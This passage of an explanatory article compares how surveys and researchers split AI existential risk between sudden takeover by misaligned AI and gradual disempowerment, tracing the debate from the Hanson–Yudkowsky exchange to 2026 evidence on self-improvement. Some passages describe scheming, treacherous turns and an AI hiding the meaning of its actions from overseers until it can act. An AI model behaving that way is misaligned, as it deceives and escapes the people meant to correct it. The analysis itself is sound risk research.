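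They did ask whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into particular dangers, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Takeover by humans using AI, such as a permanent authoritarian state, scored +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. Takeover by misaligned AI scored −0.14. The question was about changes to the current allocation, so someone could think that misaligned AI accounts for most of the risk and still want additional effort to go elsewhere. One respondent explained that their answers mainly reflected which problems seemed most neglected.

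Respondents' views also depended on when they expected AI to be able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. Those who saw a 50% chance of this by 2032 leaned towards more work on misaligned takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. One possible explanation is that people with shorter timelines also see a machine takeover as more likely, but urgency alone could produce the same pattern.

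Several of the leaders' comments show that a single total can hide a split. One leader put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another counted disempowerment toward the total only if few or none of humanity's values survived. The same gradual scenario could therefore raise one leader's total and leave another's unchanged.

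### Small and self-selected samples

Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey, like most of the others, has no question about how a catastrophe would unfold. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent two questions to people at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Future of Humanity Institute, and 44 replied. Both questions were about the chance that the future would turn out drastically worse than it could have been. The median answer was 20% for this happening because humanity did too little technical safety research. For it happening because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean about 40%.

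The second question's median was three times as high as the 2020 survey's, even though the question covered misalignment but not deliberate misuse and the 2020 survey counted both. Much of the gap probably comes from who answered. The five respondents who said they worked at MIRI gave a mean of 80%. Without them, the overall mean falls from about 40% to about 35%. Respondents who named a different employer gave a mean of 28%. MIRI staff made up about 19% of those who named an employer, compared with about 2% in 2020. Since MIRI is closely associated with the fast takeover scenario, the share of risk that respondents assign to fast takeover could be just as sensitive to how many MIRI staff reply.

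In late 2025, an author on the Effective Altruism Forum ran a series of polls that separated two kinds of outcome. The forum is a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, many of whom work on AI risk. One poll asked for the probability, given human-level AI, of a catastrophe with mass loss of life, and another asked for the probability of disempowerment without mass loss of life. The median answer to each was 15%.

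An equal split between violent and bloodless outcomes does not imply an equal split between fast and gradual ones. The poll's author pointed out that an AI which quickly became far more powerful than humans might not need violence to take control. Such a fast takeover would count as disempowerment, while a gradual decline that ended in extinction would count as loss of life.

The polls also had very few respondents. Twelve people answered the poll about mass loss of life, and the last three polls in the series drew five to seven answers each. In another poll, with 21 answers, about 80% of respondents did not include disempowerment among the outcomes they would call doom. One participant put 15% on mass loss of life and 60% on disempowerment, so their P(doom) could be 15% or 75%, depending on whether disempowerment counts.

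A larger forum poll would have the same weakness, because forum readers choose whether to take part. People who often think about AI risk are more likely to visit the forum, notice the poll and answer it. This self-selection can have a very large effect on estimates of total risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that the audience's mean estimate before the Harvard event was 50.5%, about three times the 16.2% that AI researchers had given in 2023. Self-selection probably explains part of the difference, but the Harvard question was also worded slightly differently, offered ranges to choose from and was asked more than two years later.

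Selection can also lower the totals. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential. It is harder to guess which way selection skews the split between routes. A forum discussion about gradual disempowerment would attract people who worry about that route, so a poll attached to it would give the gradual routes a large share even if the wider community thought a sudden takeover more likely.

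## How do individual researchers divide their own estimates?

A few researchers have published their total probability of an AI catastrophe along with the parts that make it up. These estimates can be more informative than a survey average, because one person chose all the parts and usually explained what each covers. But the researchers divided their totals differently. Some separated AI takeover from every other kind of catastrophe, and fewer separated a sudden loss of control from a slow one. Most of the numbers come from blog posts and forum comments, and several researchers warned that theirs were very rough.

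### Takeover and other catastrophes

In April 2023, Christiano estimated a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. AI takeover accounted for 22 percentage points. Another 9 points were for extinction without a takeover, for example through wars or terrorism that AI had made more destructive. The remaining 15 points were for other lasting damage during a period of very rapid technological change, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments. Takeover therefore made up 48% of the total (22 ÷ 46).

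Christiano divided the 22% into 15% for a takeover by AI systems that humans build, and 7% for a future in which those systems don't take over but build even smarter ones, and a takeover comes later. When a reader asked whether the later takeover also had to happen within the ten years, Christiano answered that almost all of his takeover probability fell within that period, and that his views weren't precise enough to draw the distinction.

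Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world and humans have failed to build systems that share their values. This definition describes an outcome, so it includes a seizure of power in a single week as well as a transfer of responsibility over many years. The 15% covers any takeover that happens before human mental work becomes obsolete, so it could include one that results from the growing reliance on automation he described in 2019. The division into 15% and 7% doesn't separate fast takeovers from slow ones, since AI systems might build their successors within days. The figures show only that fast takeover accounts for at most 48% of the risk he estimated.

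That ceiling is only approximate. Christiano told readers to treat his percentages as having half a significant figure, and wrote that he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days. If he had put takeover at 15% and left his other estimates unchanged, its share would have been 38% (15 ÷ 39). At 30%, it would have been 56% (30 ÷ 54). The share also depends partly on the numbers he trusted least. He wrote that only his 15% estimate for takeover by human-built AI had much to do with his job, and that he had thought about the rest only in passing.

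One reader, whose own estimate of the same total was 80% to 90%, had thought Christiano's was closer to 20% than to 50%. Christiano's figure for takeover alone is 22%, so the reader may have mistaken it for the total.

Another reader replied with an estimate that leaves much less room for catastrophe without takeover. The reader first set aside a 33% chance that events would fit none of the categories. Misuse, such as AI-designed weapons, had a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The reader also thought it 60% likely that people would solve alignment before AI could take over the world, and 40% likely that takeover would come first. These figures combine as follows:

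takeover = 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 24%

misuse = 0.67 × 0.1 = 7%

The reader's estimates total 31%, and takeover makes up 77% of that. Christiano's estimate for takeover is similar (22%, against the reader's 24%), but takeover's share of his total is 29 percentage points lower. Nearly all of this gap comes from the other catastrophes, to which Christiano gave 24% and the reader 7%.

Counting part of the third that the reader set aside could close this gap. If half of it consisted of catastrophes without a takeover, the total would rise to about 47% and takeover's share would fall to about 51%, close to Christiano's. The reader gave little weight to the similarity between the two sets of numbers, and guessed that it mostly showed how little information such numbers contain.

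Alexander (2026), in *My AI Opinions*, based his division on a "point of no return", after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He saw a 20% chance that the first AI systems past this point would want to eliminate humanity. If they didn't eliminate it, he saw a 30% chance that something else would permanently limit human potential. He had in mind AI that is only partly misaligned, AI that serves a regime with abhorrent values, and a nuclear war or engineered pandemic on the way to superintelligence.

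The 30% applies only to the 80% of futures that avoid the first danger, so it adds 24 percentage points (0.8 × 0.3) and brings the total to 44%. Hostile AI accounts for 45% of that total. Alexander did not publish the total himself. He gives his P(doom) as 20%, which covers only hostile AI, so it isn't directly comparable with Christiano's 46%, which is a total.

Hostile AI in Alexander's sense could also arrive by a fast or a gradual route. AI might pass the point of no return by becoming able to destroy humanity immediately, or by controlling so much of the economy and government that people could no longer coordinate to change course. He gave a 25% chance that AI would pass this point within three years after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, a 50% chance within ten years, and a 75% chance within fifty. He defined AGI as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

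Alexander's takeoff figures allow a rough guess at how much of his risk comes from fast takeovers. He gave a 25% chance that AGI would be followed within two years by a superintelligence able to produce a century's technological progress in one year, so he must have put less than 25% on a takeoff lasting only days or months. If AI were equally likely to be hostile after a takeoff of any speed, fewer than 5 of his 20 points would belong to fast takeovers, or less than about 11% of the 44% total. The true figure is probably higher, because a fast takeoff gives researchers less time to correct mistakes, but the difference can't be calculated from his numbers.

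Christiano and Alexander both assumed that people would keep trying to make AI safe. Christiano put the chance of a takeover by human-built AI at 15%, but thought it would be about 50% without any such effort, although he found that question hard to define. Alexander put the risk from hostile AI at 20%, or 50% if companies pursued safety only as far as ordinary commercial incentives encouraged them to. If his 30% for other failures stayed the same, the total risk in the second case would be 65%, and hostile AI would account for 77% of it. Two people who agree about the dangers could therefore publish very different shares if one expects safety research to work better.

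### Sudden loss of control and slow handover

Critch's estimate comes closest to a division between fast and gradual routes. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he put 35% on humanity losing control of one of the first few AGI systems and going extinct as a result. He put an additional 50% on humanity surviving that stage but gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI, then dying out through pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or a combination of these. Sudden loss of control therefore accounts for 41% of his 85% total, and gradual handover for 59%.

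The gradual part resembles Critch's production web scenario from 2021, with more attention to industries that serve only people, such as healthcare and education. These industries shrink as the machine economy grows, which Critch calls industrial dehumanization. He expects a small but increasingly powerful minority of people to accept it.

A reader asked Critch whether the two parts of his estimate overlapped, since AI capable enough to run the whole economy might also be capable of a sudden takeover. Critch replied that if humans lose control of an AI system and then die because machine industry displaces them, he counts the extinction under the 35%, because nobody could have prevented it after control was lost. The 50% includes only futures with no such loss of control, so he could add the two numbers.

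The rule classifies each future by how humans lose control, regardless of what eventually kills them. Classifying futures by cause of death instead would move part of the 35% to the gradual side. Every 5 points moved would lower the sudden share by about 6 percentage points (5 ÷ 85).

Critch's 35% is his probability of a definite loss-of-control event, which is not quite the same as a fast takeover. That description and his view that the best protection would be regulation prohibiting uncontrolled intelligence explosions suggest he had something like Bostrom's scenario in mind. But he didn't specify how long takeoff would last or require a single system to dominate. His 59% is a share of all the extinctions he considered, including some in which no AI disobeys, because he thinks the machines in a gradual handover might obey owners who don't care whether humanity survives.

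In 2025, a forum commenter defending the argument of Kulveit and colleagues gave the gradual routes an even larger share. The commenter put about 40% on something like gradual disempowerment, or an extreme concentration of power with a loss of democracy. They put about 20% on scheming, in which AI systems hide their real goals while appearing to cooperate, and about 10% on scheming leading to a direct takeover after safeguards. If the 40% and the 10% don't overlap, they total 50%, and direct takeover makes up a fifth of that total.

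This share is probably too low as a share of existential catastrophe. The 40% includes futures in which a few humans rule everyone else, and some of those regimes might eventually fall. Direct takeover would make up a third of the total if only half of the 40% were permanent enough to count (10 ÷ 30), or if the whole 40% counted but safeguards failed and all 20 percentage points of scheming ended in takeover (20 ÷ 60).

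### Rankings without a full division

Other researchers have said which route they consider more likely without giving a number for each. One commenter put the total risk at 20% to 30% and attributed most of it to the problem of managing complex systems of many AIs and to an economy that no longer depends on people. The commenter expected researchers to align individual systems well enough to prevent any one of them from taking over. That would leave less than half of the total, or under 10% to 15%, for takeover by a single system.

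Another commenter, writing after Duvenaud's interview with 80,000 Hours in early 2026, took nearly the opposite view. The commenter put misaligned takeover at around 40%. They did not expect humans to lose power to AI without such a takeover, unless people deliberately appointed AI successors, and thought the chance of that too small to change how they talked about the risk. Takeover would then account for nearly all of the risk from AI systems gaining power.

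Even so, the fast share in this second view could be much lower than the takeover share. The commenter counted as a takeover any case in which AI systems gain resources by mostly illegitimate means, including a carefully planned, bloodless capture of governments, which might take years. The commenter would not count a case in which misaligned AI systems came to own almost everything through trade, although the result for humans might be much the same.

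A third person in that discussion put extinction at 15% to 30% and assigned perhaps 90% of the remaining probability to permanent disempowerment, in which people survive with a tiny fraction of the available resources. That implies a 63% to 77% chance of disempowerment, which is 68% to 84% of a combined risk of more than 90%. These figures divide the risk by outcome, and either outcome could follow a fast or a slow loss of control.

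*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, estimates the relative likelihood of different dangers but gives no overall probability. It rates scenarios in which all humans lose power, even though researchers have solved the technical problem of alignment, as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If the comparison is with those two dangers combined, the scenarios make up 1/11 of the total risk from all three, or 9%. If it is with each separately and the two are equally likely, they make up 1/21, or 5%.

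But the 5% to 9% share covers only some gradual routes. The notes count a slow loss of control to mildly misaligned AI as misalignment risk, and a slow process that leaves only a small elite in power as power concentration. Most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe could therefore fall under those two larger categories.

### Totals without a division

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, how his probability of doom broke down between acute and gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud gave a single figure, a 70% to 80% chance that almost everything he values will have been destroyed by 2100, whether or not people are still alive. His figure would be only 5% to 10% if he counted a flourishing world of competing machines as a good outcome.

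Duvenaud gave the 70% to 80% in answer to a question about both gradual disempowerment and more sudden takeover. Wiblin's written summary, which dates the interview to 21 August 2025, presents the number alongside Duvenaud's argument about gradual disempowerment, so a reader could easily take it for the risk of that route alone. Duvenaud remained very worried about more sudden takeover, which he had worked on at the AI company Anthropic.

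He had also just explained why he would find a two-way division difficult. In the future he considers most likely, society goes some way towards gradual disempowerment, and then either alignment fails or a much faster takeover happens. Such a future belongs to the fast route if the takeover would have succeeded without the earlier dependence on AI. But if the takeover needed automated armies and an economy that people no longer understood, gradual disempowerment was a large part of the cause.

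Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, likewise gave only a total in September 2026. He put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that he considered the risk from existing models low but worried about future systems that could improve themselves. This suggests that fast takeover was one of his main concerns. His estimate leaves out most gradual scenarios because it covers only ten years.

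The other well-known estimates that Axios lists are also totals. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%, and Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going very badly, which need not mean extinction. Christiano wrote in September 2026 that he expected humanity to lose control permanently if it built superintelligence without more robust alignment. This prediction is conditional, so it doesn't replace his 2023 figures.

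Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also made a conditional claim in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a critic of the book, argues that the book's thesis is its title, applied to superintelligence built with modern methods. On this reading, the book doesn't argue for any particular level of confidence. To get a total risk estimate from the thesis, a reader would need a probability that it is true and a probability that someone builds such a system. To divide that total between fast and gradual routes, the reader would also need a view on how quickly humans would lose control.

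When someone gives only a total risk, dates can't be used to work out how they divide it between fast and gradual routes. A slow handover that began in the 2020s could kill everyone by 2050, and a fast takeover could happen after 2050. According to a listener's account of a podcast, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, put his P(doom) at about 12% and the chance of extinction by 2050 at 9% or more, so extinction by 2050 makes up at least three-quarters of his total. The listener's own figures were 60% and 10%, so it makes up about 17% of theirs.

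### Which estimates can be compared

The table includes the estimates that have enough parts to calculate a share. The totals for Alexander and the 2025 comment were calculated from their parts.

| Estimate | Total | Parts | Share of total | Time horizon | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, April 2023 | 46% | AI takeover 22%; extinction without takeover 9%; other lasting damage 15% | Takeover, 48% | Ten years after AI makes human labour obsolete | Any irreversible damage to humanity's future |
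| Reader's reply to Christiano | 31% | AI takeover 24%; misuse 7% | Takeover, 77% | None stated | Takeover and misuse, with a further 33% left unclassified |
| Critch, 2024 | 85% | Loss of control of an early AGI 35%; gradual handover 50% | Sudden loss of control, 41% | All humans dead by 2050 | Extinction only |
| Forum comment, 2025 | 50%, if the parts don't overlap | Direct takeover 10%; gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power 40% | Direct takeover, 20% | None stated | Includes loss of democracy |
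| Alexander, June 2026 | 44% | AI that wants to eliminate humanity 20%; other permanent limits on human potential 24% | Hostile AI, 45% | None stated | Any permanent loss of human potential |

Christiano's estimate is easiest to compare with the reader's reply, which responds to his categories. Comparing it with Alexander's is also reasonable, because both totals include wars, bad regimes and other disasters that don't require a takeover. But their shares of 48% and 45% are a little less alike than they look. If partly misaligned AI systems came to rule the world but didn't want to kill anyone, Christiano would count that as a takeover, while Alexander would put it in his second category.

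Critch and the 2025 commenter both divide the risk between a sudden route and a gradual one, and both assign more than half to the gradual route. Their exact shares for the sudden route, 41% and 20%, are harder to compare because Critch counted only futures in which everyone dies, while the commenter included political outcomes that people could survive and perhaps reverse.

Christiano's 48% and Critch's 41% are not directly comparable because the two researchers divide the risk differently. Most of Critch's gradual handover ends with AI systems running the world, so much of it would count as takeover under Christiano's definition, and Critch's takeover share could then be close to 100%. Under Critch's rule, an unknown part of Christiano's 22% would count as gradual, and Christiano's share for sudden loss of control would fall below 48%.

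Averaging the five shares would be meaningless for the same reason. These few people also volunteered their numbers, so they don't represent researchers in general. Respondents to the 2020 survey gave "Superintelligence" a mean share of 16% of all AI catastrophes, while Critch gave sudden loss of control 41%. Part of the difference arises because Critch divided extinction into only two routes.

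## How has the split changed since the early 2010s?

No survey appears to have asked the same people at two different dates how they divide AI risk among routes, so the evidence of change since the early 2010s is mostly in what people wrote. Writing about AI risk moved from sudden takeover towards gradual routes between about 2018 and 2021, and partly back again in 2025 and 2026. These shifts do not necessarily mean that people changed their estimates, because a scenario can attract new essays when it is neglected, even if no one thinks it has become more likely. Direct evidence about probabilities is much scarcer. The best comes from the 2020 survey of safety and governance researchers, in which 69% said they had lowered their estimate for "Superintelligence" since entering the field.

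### The case for a sudden jump, 2008 to 2014

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI on the blog Overcoming Bias. According to the foreword to their collected posts, the main question was whether generally intelligent AI systems could improve their own abilities very quickly, or "foom". They debated live in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an online summary.

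Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to rewrite its own methods of thinking would be improving its own ability to improve. This process would either soon stop, because each improvement made the next one harder to find, or accelerate enormously. Steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely. He also pointed out that chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA but have nothing like human technology, which suggested to him that general intelligence might have a threshold beyond which ability rises sharply.

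According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI to develop as farming and industry had, with many people inventing and improving technologies over decades or centuries. In 2014 he explained that he could accept rapid growth across the whole economy, but not a "local explosion", in which a single project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources goes within weeks from being weaker than one person with ordinary tools to being able to take over the world. He thought intelligence was a collection of many separate skills, each of which needs its own good software. Everyone else is trying to improve that software too, and any feedback from better tools would help them almost as much as it helped the project. He compared the idea to that of someone in the year 1000 who hears that industry will be powerful and will involve iron and coal, and imagines a blacksmith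 forging an industry by himself and waving it about in the town square until everyone bows down.

If Hanson was right, a fast takeover was much less likely than Yudkowsky thought. But Hanson's objection was not a reason to expect a gradual catastrophe instead. At this stage the disagreement was mainly about how large the risk of a fast takeover was, not about how to divide the total risk between fast takeover and other routes.

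Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made a book-length case for a sudden takeover. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identified three features of its argument: a focus on misalignment, an assumption that AI ability would jump discontinuously, and the conclusion that an existential catastrophe was likely. The jump supported this conclusion because it would let one system gain a decisive strategic advantage over all the others, and because people couldn't learn to align AI by trial and error if the first serious error could be fatal. It also made a "treacherous turn" more plausible, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on its makers once it is strong. If abilities grew gradually, less capable systems would presumably try to deceive people first and get caught.

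The book also has a chapter on multipolar outcomes, in which no single AI dominates. In it, Bostrom compared human workers with horses, which machines had largely replaced. Once a machine can do everything a person can, it is hard to see how the person could earn more than the machine costs to run, and wages might fall below what people need to live on. Eleven years later, Kulveit and colleagues described a more severe outcome that involves much the same problem. Grace noted in her reading group on the book that Bostrom gave multipolar outcomes little space, but she thought this probably did not reflect a wider consensus that they were less likely or less important.

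The same reading group shows that some later champions of gradual scenarios had not changed their minds. In an October discussion led by Grace (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), participants considered a claim that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano replied that even this increase would raise the team's output to only about $10 trillion, a modest fraction of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's armed forces. He thought a company that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets seized than to steal everyone else's.

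Christiano did see one way for a small group to gain power quickly. If the ability to do AI research suddenly became by far the most valuable resource in the world, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He called such an abrupt change "not too likely", and thought clearer communication and better decisions could make it even less likely. So in the year *Superintelligence* came out, more than four years before he published *What failure looks like*, Christiano was already sceptical of a sudden jump.

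### The turn towards slower scenarios, 2018 to 2021

In February 2018, Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" gave a measurable definition of slow takeoff, in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. Hanson had put the current doubling time at about 15 years, or just under 5% annual growth, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would mean growth at about four times the current rate.

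Christiano argued in the essay that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as large an effect on the world. If both claims are true, weaker systems will transform the economy before the strongest systems exist. He thought the history of technology supported this reasoning, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

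Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. If the last AI system before the breakthrough were as useless as a chimpanzee, people would have little warning. But evolution did not select chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas AI developers try to make every generation of systems useful. Christiano therefore expected the most powerful AI to arrive in a world that weaker AI had already thrown into turmoil. No project would then have the huge lead over an unprepared world that the classic fast takeover requires.

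*What failure looks like* followed in 2019 and described how a catastrophe could happen without such a lead. Adamczewski published his account of the shift that May, having written it in February. Many of its ideas came from Ben Garfinkel, another researcher who examined the case for AI risk critically. Adamczewski found that Christiano and Grace had dropped the assumption of a discontinuous jump but kept the focus on misalignment. They thought misaligned systems could spread through the economy until human values no longer shaped the future. Other writers had also dropped the focus on misalignment, and worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that would erode human values.

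Adamczewski did not conclude that the newer arguments were better. They had mostly appeared in short blog posts, in far less detail than Bostrom had given his argument. Adamczewski found it unclear why, if AI develops gradually, people could not correct misalignment while the systems were still weak. He also thought that misuse, war and competition would rarely cause harm on an existential scale, and that similar worries apply to many important technologies. One reader replied that early misalignment could be obvious and still hard to fix, and that companies might keep using a slightly misaligned system because it was useful enough. This reply defends the misalignment part of the gradual case but does not address his other objections.

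Adamczewski also pointed out that it was often unclear which argument motivated a particular person to work on AI risk. The philosopher Will MacAskill said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that "many of the most prominent people are no longer pushing the Bostrom arguments", but added that he had no idea how many people accepted each argument. His remark is evidence of what leading figures promoted in public, but it doesn't establish that they considered Bostrom's scenario less likely than before.

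*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay written soon after MacAskill's interview, disputes the idea that researchers had changed their basic assumptions. It argues that they had only become less confident that AI ability would jump discontinuously. Progress can be extremely fast and still be continuous if it follows a single accelerating trend.

The essay compares AI with earlier inventions to explain when technology advances suddenly. Guns improved through many separate inventions, and early ones were in some ways worse than crossbows, so progress was roughly continuous. Powered flight arrived more suddenly, mainly because few people were working on it and a small team could make several breakthroughs in a row. Nuclear weapons arrived suddenly because a chain reaction doesn't happen at all until every necessary part is in place. AI is too valuable to be neglected as flight was,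 so a discontinuous takeoff would require a threshold like the bomb's, below which self-improvement dies out and above which it sustains itself.

On this account, the old argument about self-improvement was still right about what would happen once AI reached human level. Christiano told 80,000 Hours that safety researchers roughly agreed that progress would have "probably exploded" by then. They disagreed about the period before that. An AI that could speed up research enormously would probably have predecessors that sped it up a little, so progress would accelerate well before AI reached human level, and human-level AI would arrive sooner.

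This reply seems right about how fast researchers expected AI to progress, but the split could still have changed. According to the essay, continuous progress could cause serious and possibly existential problems before the period in which people had expected a fast takeoff. Someone who accepts this has a reason to move some probability from the fast route to those earlier problems. But a single system could still seize control at the end of a continuous takeoff, so being less confident in a discontinuity doesn't determine how much probability to move.

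New people joining the field may explain some of the shift, since they can change its average view even if nobody changes their mind. One participant in the discussion of Adamczewski's essay thought that some people in 2010 must already have seen misuse as the main danger, and that such people had since joined the group whose opinions get counted.

On 31 March 2021, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which moved the argument further from Bostrom's. It addressed part of Adamczewski's complaint because its stories were about extinction, not only a loss of value through competition. The stories included no probability for any outcome.

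Yudkowsky did not accept the slower picture. In a discussion dated 14 September 2021 (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he worked through "Takeoff speeds" passage by passage. He expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI killed everyone within seconds, partly because he thought new technology reaches the economy slowly. For example, he thought AI that could design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day would save little time, because regulation, not design, was holding up vaccines. On this view, growth would stay near its usual trend until some system could get around such obstacles altogether.

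Yudkowsky's other reason was that a small gain in ability can produce a large change in behaviour. Suppose a misaligned AI can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from the people who run it. It has a strong motive to do nothing suspicious, since they would catch it. A slightly better system that is certain it can hide everything has no such motive, and may act at once. He accepted that almost every invention has precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology must have even 10% of the effect. His examples included DeepMind's AlphaGo, which broke the trend in computer Go although it added little to earlier AI technology.

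The two men differed less in their probabilities than in their descriptions of the future. In a related discussion, Christiano, the best-known advocate of a slow takeoff, still gave about a 30% chance to a fast one, in which the economy doubles in one year without first doubling over four. He gave perhaps 10% to 20% to the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagined. Neither figure is a share of catastrophe risk. Christiano had intended his threshold for a fast takeoff to be faster than anything in the historical record. When a reader pointed out two apparent precedents from around the time of the agricultural revolution, he accepted that he had probably been wrong about that, though he doubted the ancient data.

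### What respondents to the 2020 survey said about their earlier views

In the 2020 survey, 69% of those who answered said their probability for the "Superintelligence" scenario had gone down since their first year in AI safety or governance. That is about 52 people if all 75 respondents answered the question. No other figure directly measures how specialists' beliefs about the routes have changed.

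The organisers cautioned that respondents might have decided that something else was likely to happen first, rather than come to doubt a fast takeoff or any other premise of the scenario. This is pre-emption, in which an earlier catastrophe makes a later one less likely by removing the chance for it to happen.

Suppose a researcher believes that a fast takeover has a 20% chance of happening if no other catastrophe comes first. When she enters the field, she knows of no earlier danger, so fast takeover accounts for all of her 20% total risk. She later concludes that there is a 30% chance that a war or a slow loss of control will destroy humanity's potential before a fast takeover could occur. Her probability for a fast takeover falls to 14% (0.7 × 20%), while her total risk rises from 20% to 44% (30% + 14%). Fast takeover's share of the total therefore falls to 32% (14 ÷ 44). She would be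 among the 69%, though she is as worried as ever about what a self-improving AI would do.

The 69% also gives only the direction of the change. A respondent who went from 90% to 85% counts the same as one who went from 90% to 5%. Respondents entered the field in different years and had to rely on memory for what they thought then, since nobody had recorded their opinions at the time. The published results don't show how large the typical drop was or when it happened, so they can't be used to work out a fast share for 2014.

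The starting points may also have been unusually high. "Superintelligence" was for years the most prominent account of AI risk, and the people it convinced had an obvious reason to join the field. They would likely lower their estimates somewhat as they met other arguments, even if opinion among everyone who had read the book stayed the same. The survey would also miss anyone who changed their mind so completely that they left the field.

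Some of the probability that respondents took away from "Superintelligence" may have gone to war or misuse rather than to gradual routes. The option also described a single system, so a respondent who had once imagined one AI seizing the world within days, and now imagined several doing so together, would have lowered their estimate without expecting a slower takeover.

### How "slow" came to mean a few years

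As interest in gradual scenarios grew, the timescales people associated with a slow takeoff became much shorter. In 2008, Hanson imagined a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, and Bostrom used the same range for his slow category in 2014. In 2018, Christiano wrote that the gap between AI that raises annual growth to 50% and AI that raises it to 100% would probably be years, not decades.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model of AI takeoff shortened the timescale again. He estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to all of them. Significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes this as a version of what people had called slow takeoff, and compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but dangerously steep.

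Takeoff is usually defined as starting when AI is roughly at human level, and the part of Davidson's forecast after that point lasts less than a year. Someone who starts counting at 20% of jobs could call the forecast slow, while someone who starts at 100% could call it close to fast. A researcher who moved from Bostrom's picture to Davidson's might therefore say they now believe in slow takeoff, while still expecting humans to have only months to respond to superhuman AI.

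Kokotajlo objected to measuring takeoff by economic growth. He argued that humanity could pass a point of no return well before or well after growth accelerated, that it would probably happen before, and that most of the risk came from those cases. If he is right, normal economic growth offers little reassurance about a sudden takeover, and the difference between Christiano's and Yudkowsky's growth forecasts matters less to the split than it first seems to.

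### Attention to both routes in 2025

*Gradual Disempowerment*, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues published in January 2025, drew new attention to slow routes. The 2020 survey had no option for this scenario, so there is no baseline for measuring any increase in its share.

Two other works from 2025 brought rapid scenarios back to prominence. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and several co-authors, describes AI systems taking over AI research, with superintelligence following within about a year. Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made the older case to a general audience. Their success may have changed what the public thinks of when it hears about AI risk. But they are weak evidence of a shift in specialists' opinions, because their lead authors had not recently changed their minds. Yudkowsky had argued for a sudden end since 2008, and in 2019 Kokotajlo had described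 one system pulling ahead of all the others.

*AI 2027* also shows how the idea of self-improvement had changed. The original idea was that one "seed AI" would rewrite its own code. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* notes that people talked about this less once machine learning had produced large gains without it. In the later version, AI systems inside companies do more and more of the research that goes into their successors. This process can speed up gradually at first, as Christiano expected, and still become too fast for people to supervise. Someone who finds this convincing could both expect a continuous takeoff and put most of their probability on a fast takeover.

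### Evidence from 2026 on whether takeoff will be fast

By September 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were saying that AI self-improvement had begun. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "is starting to happen across the industry". Others, including Hinton, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, also made public statements that month about AI building AI.

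The measured effects were more modest. Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress, and Cunningham and others concluded in a September 2026 paper that the feedback loops in which AI helps improve AI were not yet self-sustaining. The claims are compatible, because AI can contribute a good deal to AI research before those loops become self-sustaining.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose every improvement in AI makes possible a further improvement *g* times as large, which makes possible another, and so on. If *g* is less than 1, the improvements add up to a finite total:

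total improvement = 1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − *g*)

With *g* at 0.5, the feedback doubles the effect of the original improvement, and with *g* at 0.9, it multiplies the effect by ten. In both cases the process eventually runs down and needs new effort from outside. When *g* is 1 or more, the process sustains itself, and only factors outside the model, such as a shortage of computing hardware, limit the total.

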